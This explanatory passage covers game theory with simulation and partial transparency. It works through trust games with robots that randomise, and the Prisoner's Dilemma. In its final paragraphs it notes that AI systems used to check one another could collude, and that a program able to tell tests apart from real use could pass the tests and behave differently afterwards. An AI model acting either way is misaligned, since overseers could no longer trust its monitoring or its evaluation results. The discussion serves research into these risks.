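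When lack of trust is the only obstacle to an outcome that is better for both players, simulation generally makes that outcome possible. In zero-sum games, simulation benefits only the simulator, and in games where cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy, it can harm both players.

### When the simulator can't foresee the randomness

In the trust game with Bobble, simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* considers a simulator that learns only the probabilities of the other player's actions, because that player can randomise in a way nobody can predict. This is the difference between a predictor that learns the agent's action and one that learns only its policy.

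Suppose Alice gets 20 from trusting a robot that cooperates and loses 100 if it defects. Its owner, Bob, gets 20 or 100, and simulation costs her 2. Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates. But Alice will trust any robot that cooperates with probability p as long as

20p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 0,

which holds when p is at least 5/6, or about 83.3 percent. Bob therefore does better with a robot that cooperates just that often. Alice then expects nothing from trusting it and has paid 2 to find this out, so she won't simulate. Without simulation, Bob's best robot always defects. The only equilibrium is for Alice to walk out, as if simulation had never been available.

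Simulation helps again if Alice has a cautious alternative. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially. If it then cooperates, she and Bob each gain 10, and if it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell how far she trusts it. After simulating, she prefers full trust only if p is at least 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason not to set p lower than that.

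In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits this robot, but 8 percent of the time he submits one that always defects, which gives Alice a reason to check. She simulates the robot about 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts it partially without simulating it. With the payoffs in thousands of dollars, Alice expects about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. This kind of simulation never helps if the robot sees what Alice has done before it acts.

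### Seeing only part of the other program

A program may have even less information than this. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. That belief depends on which program the opponent submitted, but several possible opponent programs may lead to the same belief.

They prove that partial information can be worthless. If each player can always replace their program with one that acts differently but produces the same belief in the opponent, the equilibria in which neither randomises over programs have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Neal's statistical predictor, which treats everyone in a category alike, has a similar limitation.

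In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in a model where successful programs spread through a population. They see this as a concern because some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and cooperating systems could collude against the people relying on the check.

Their result also applies to testing a program by running it on a set of inputs. If the program can tell those tests from the real interaction, it can pass them all and still behave differently in that interaction.
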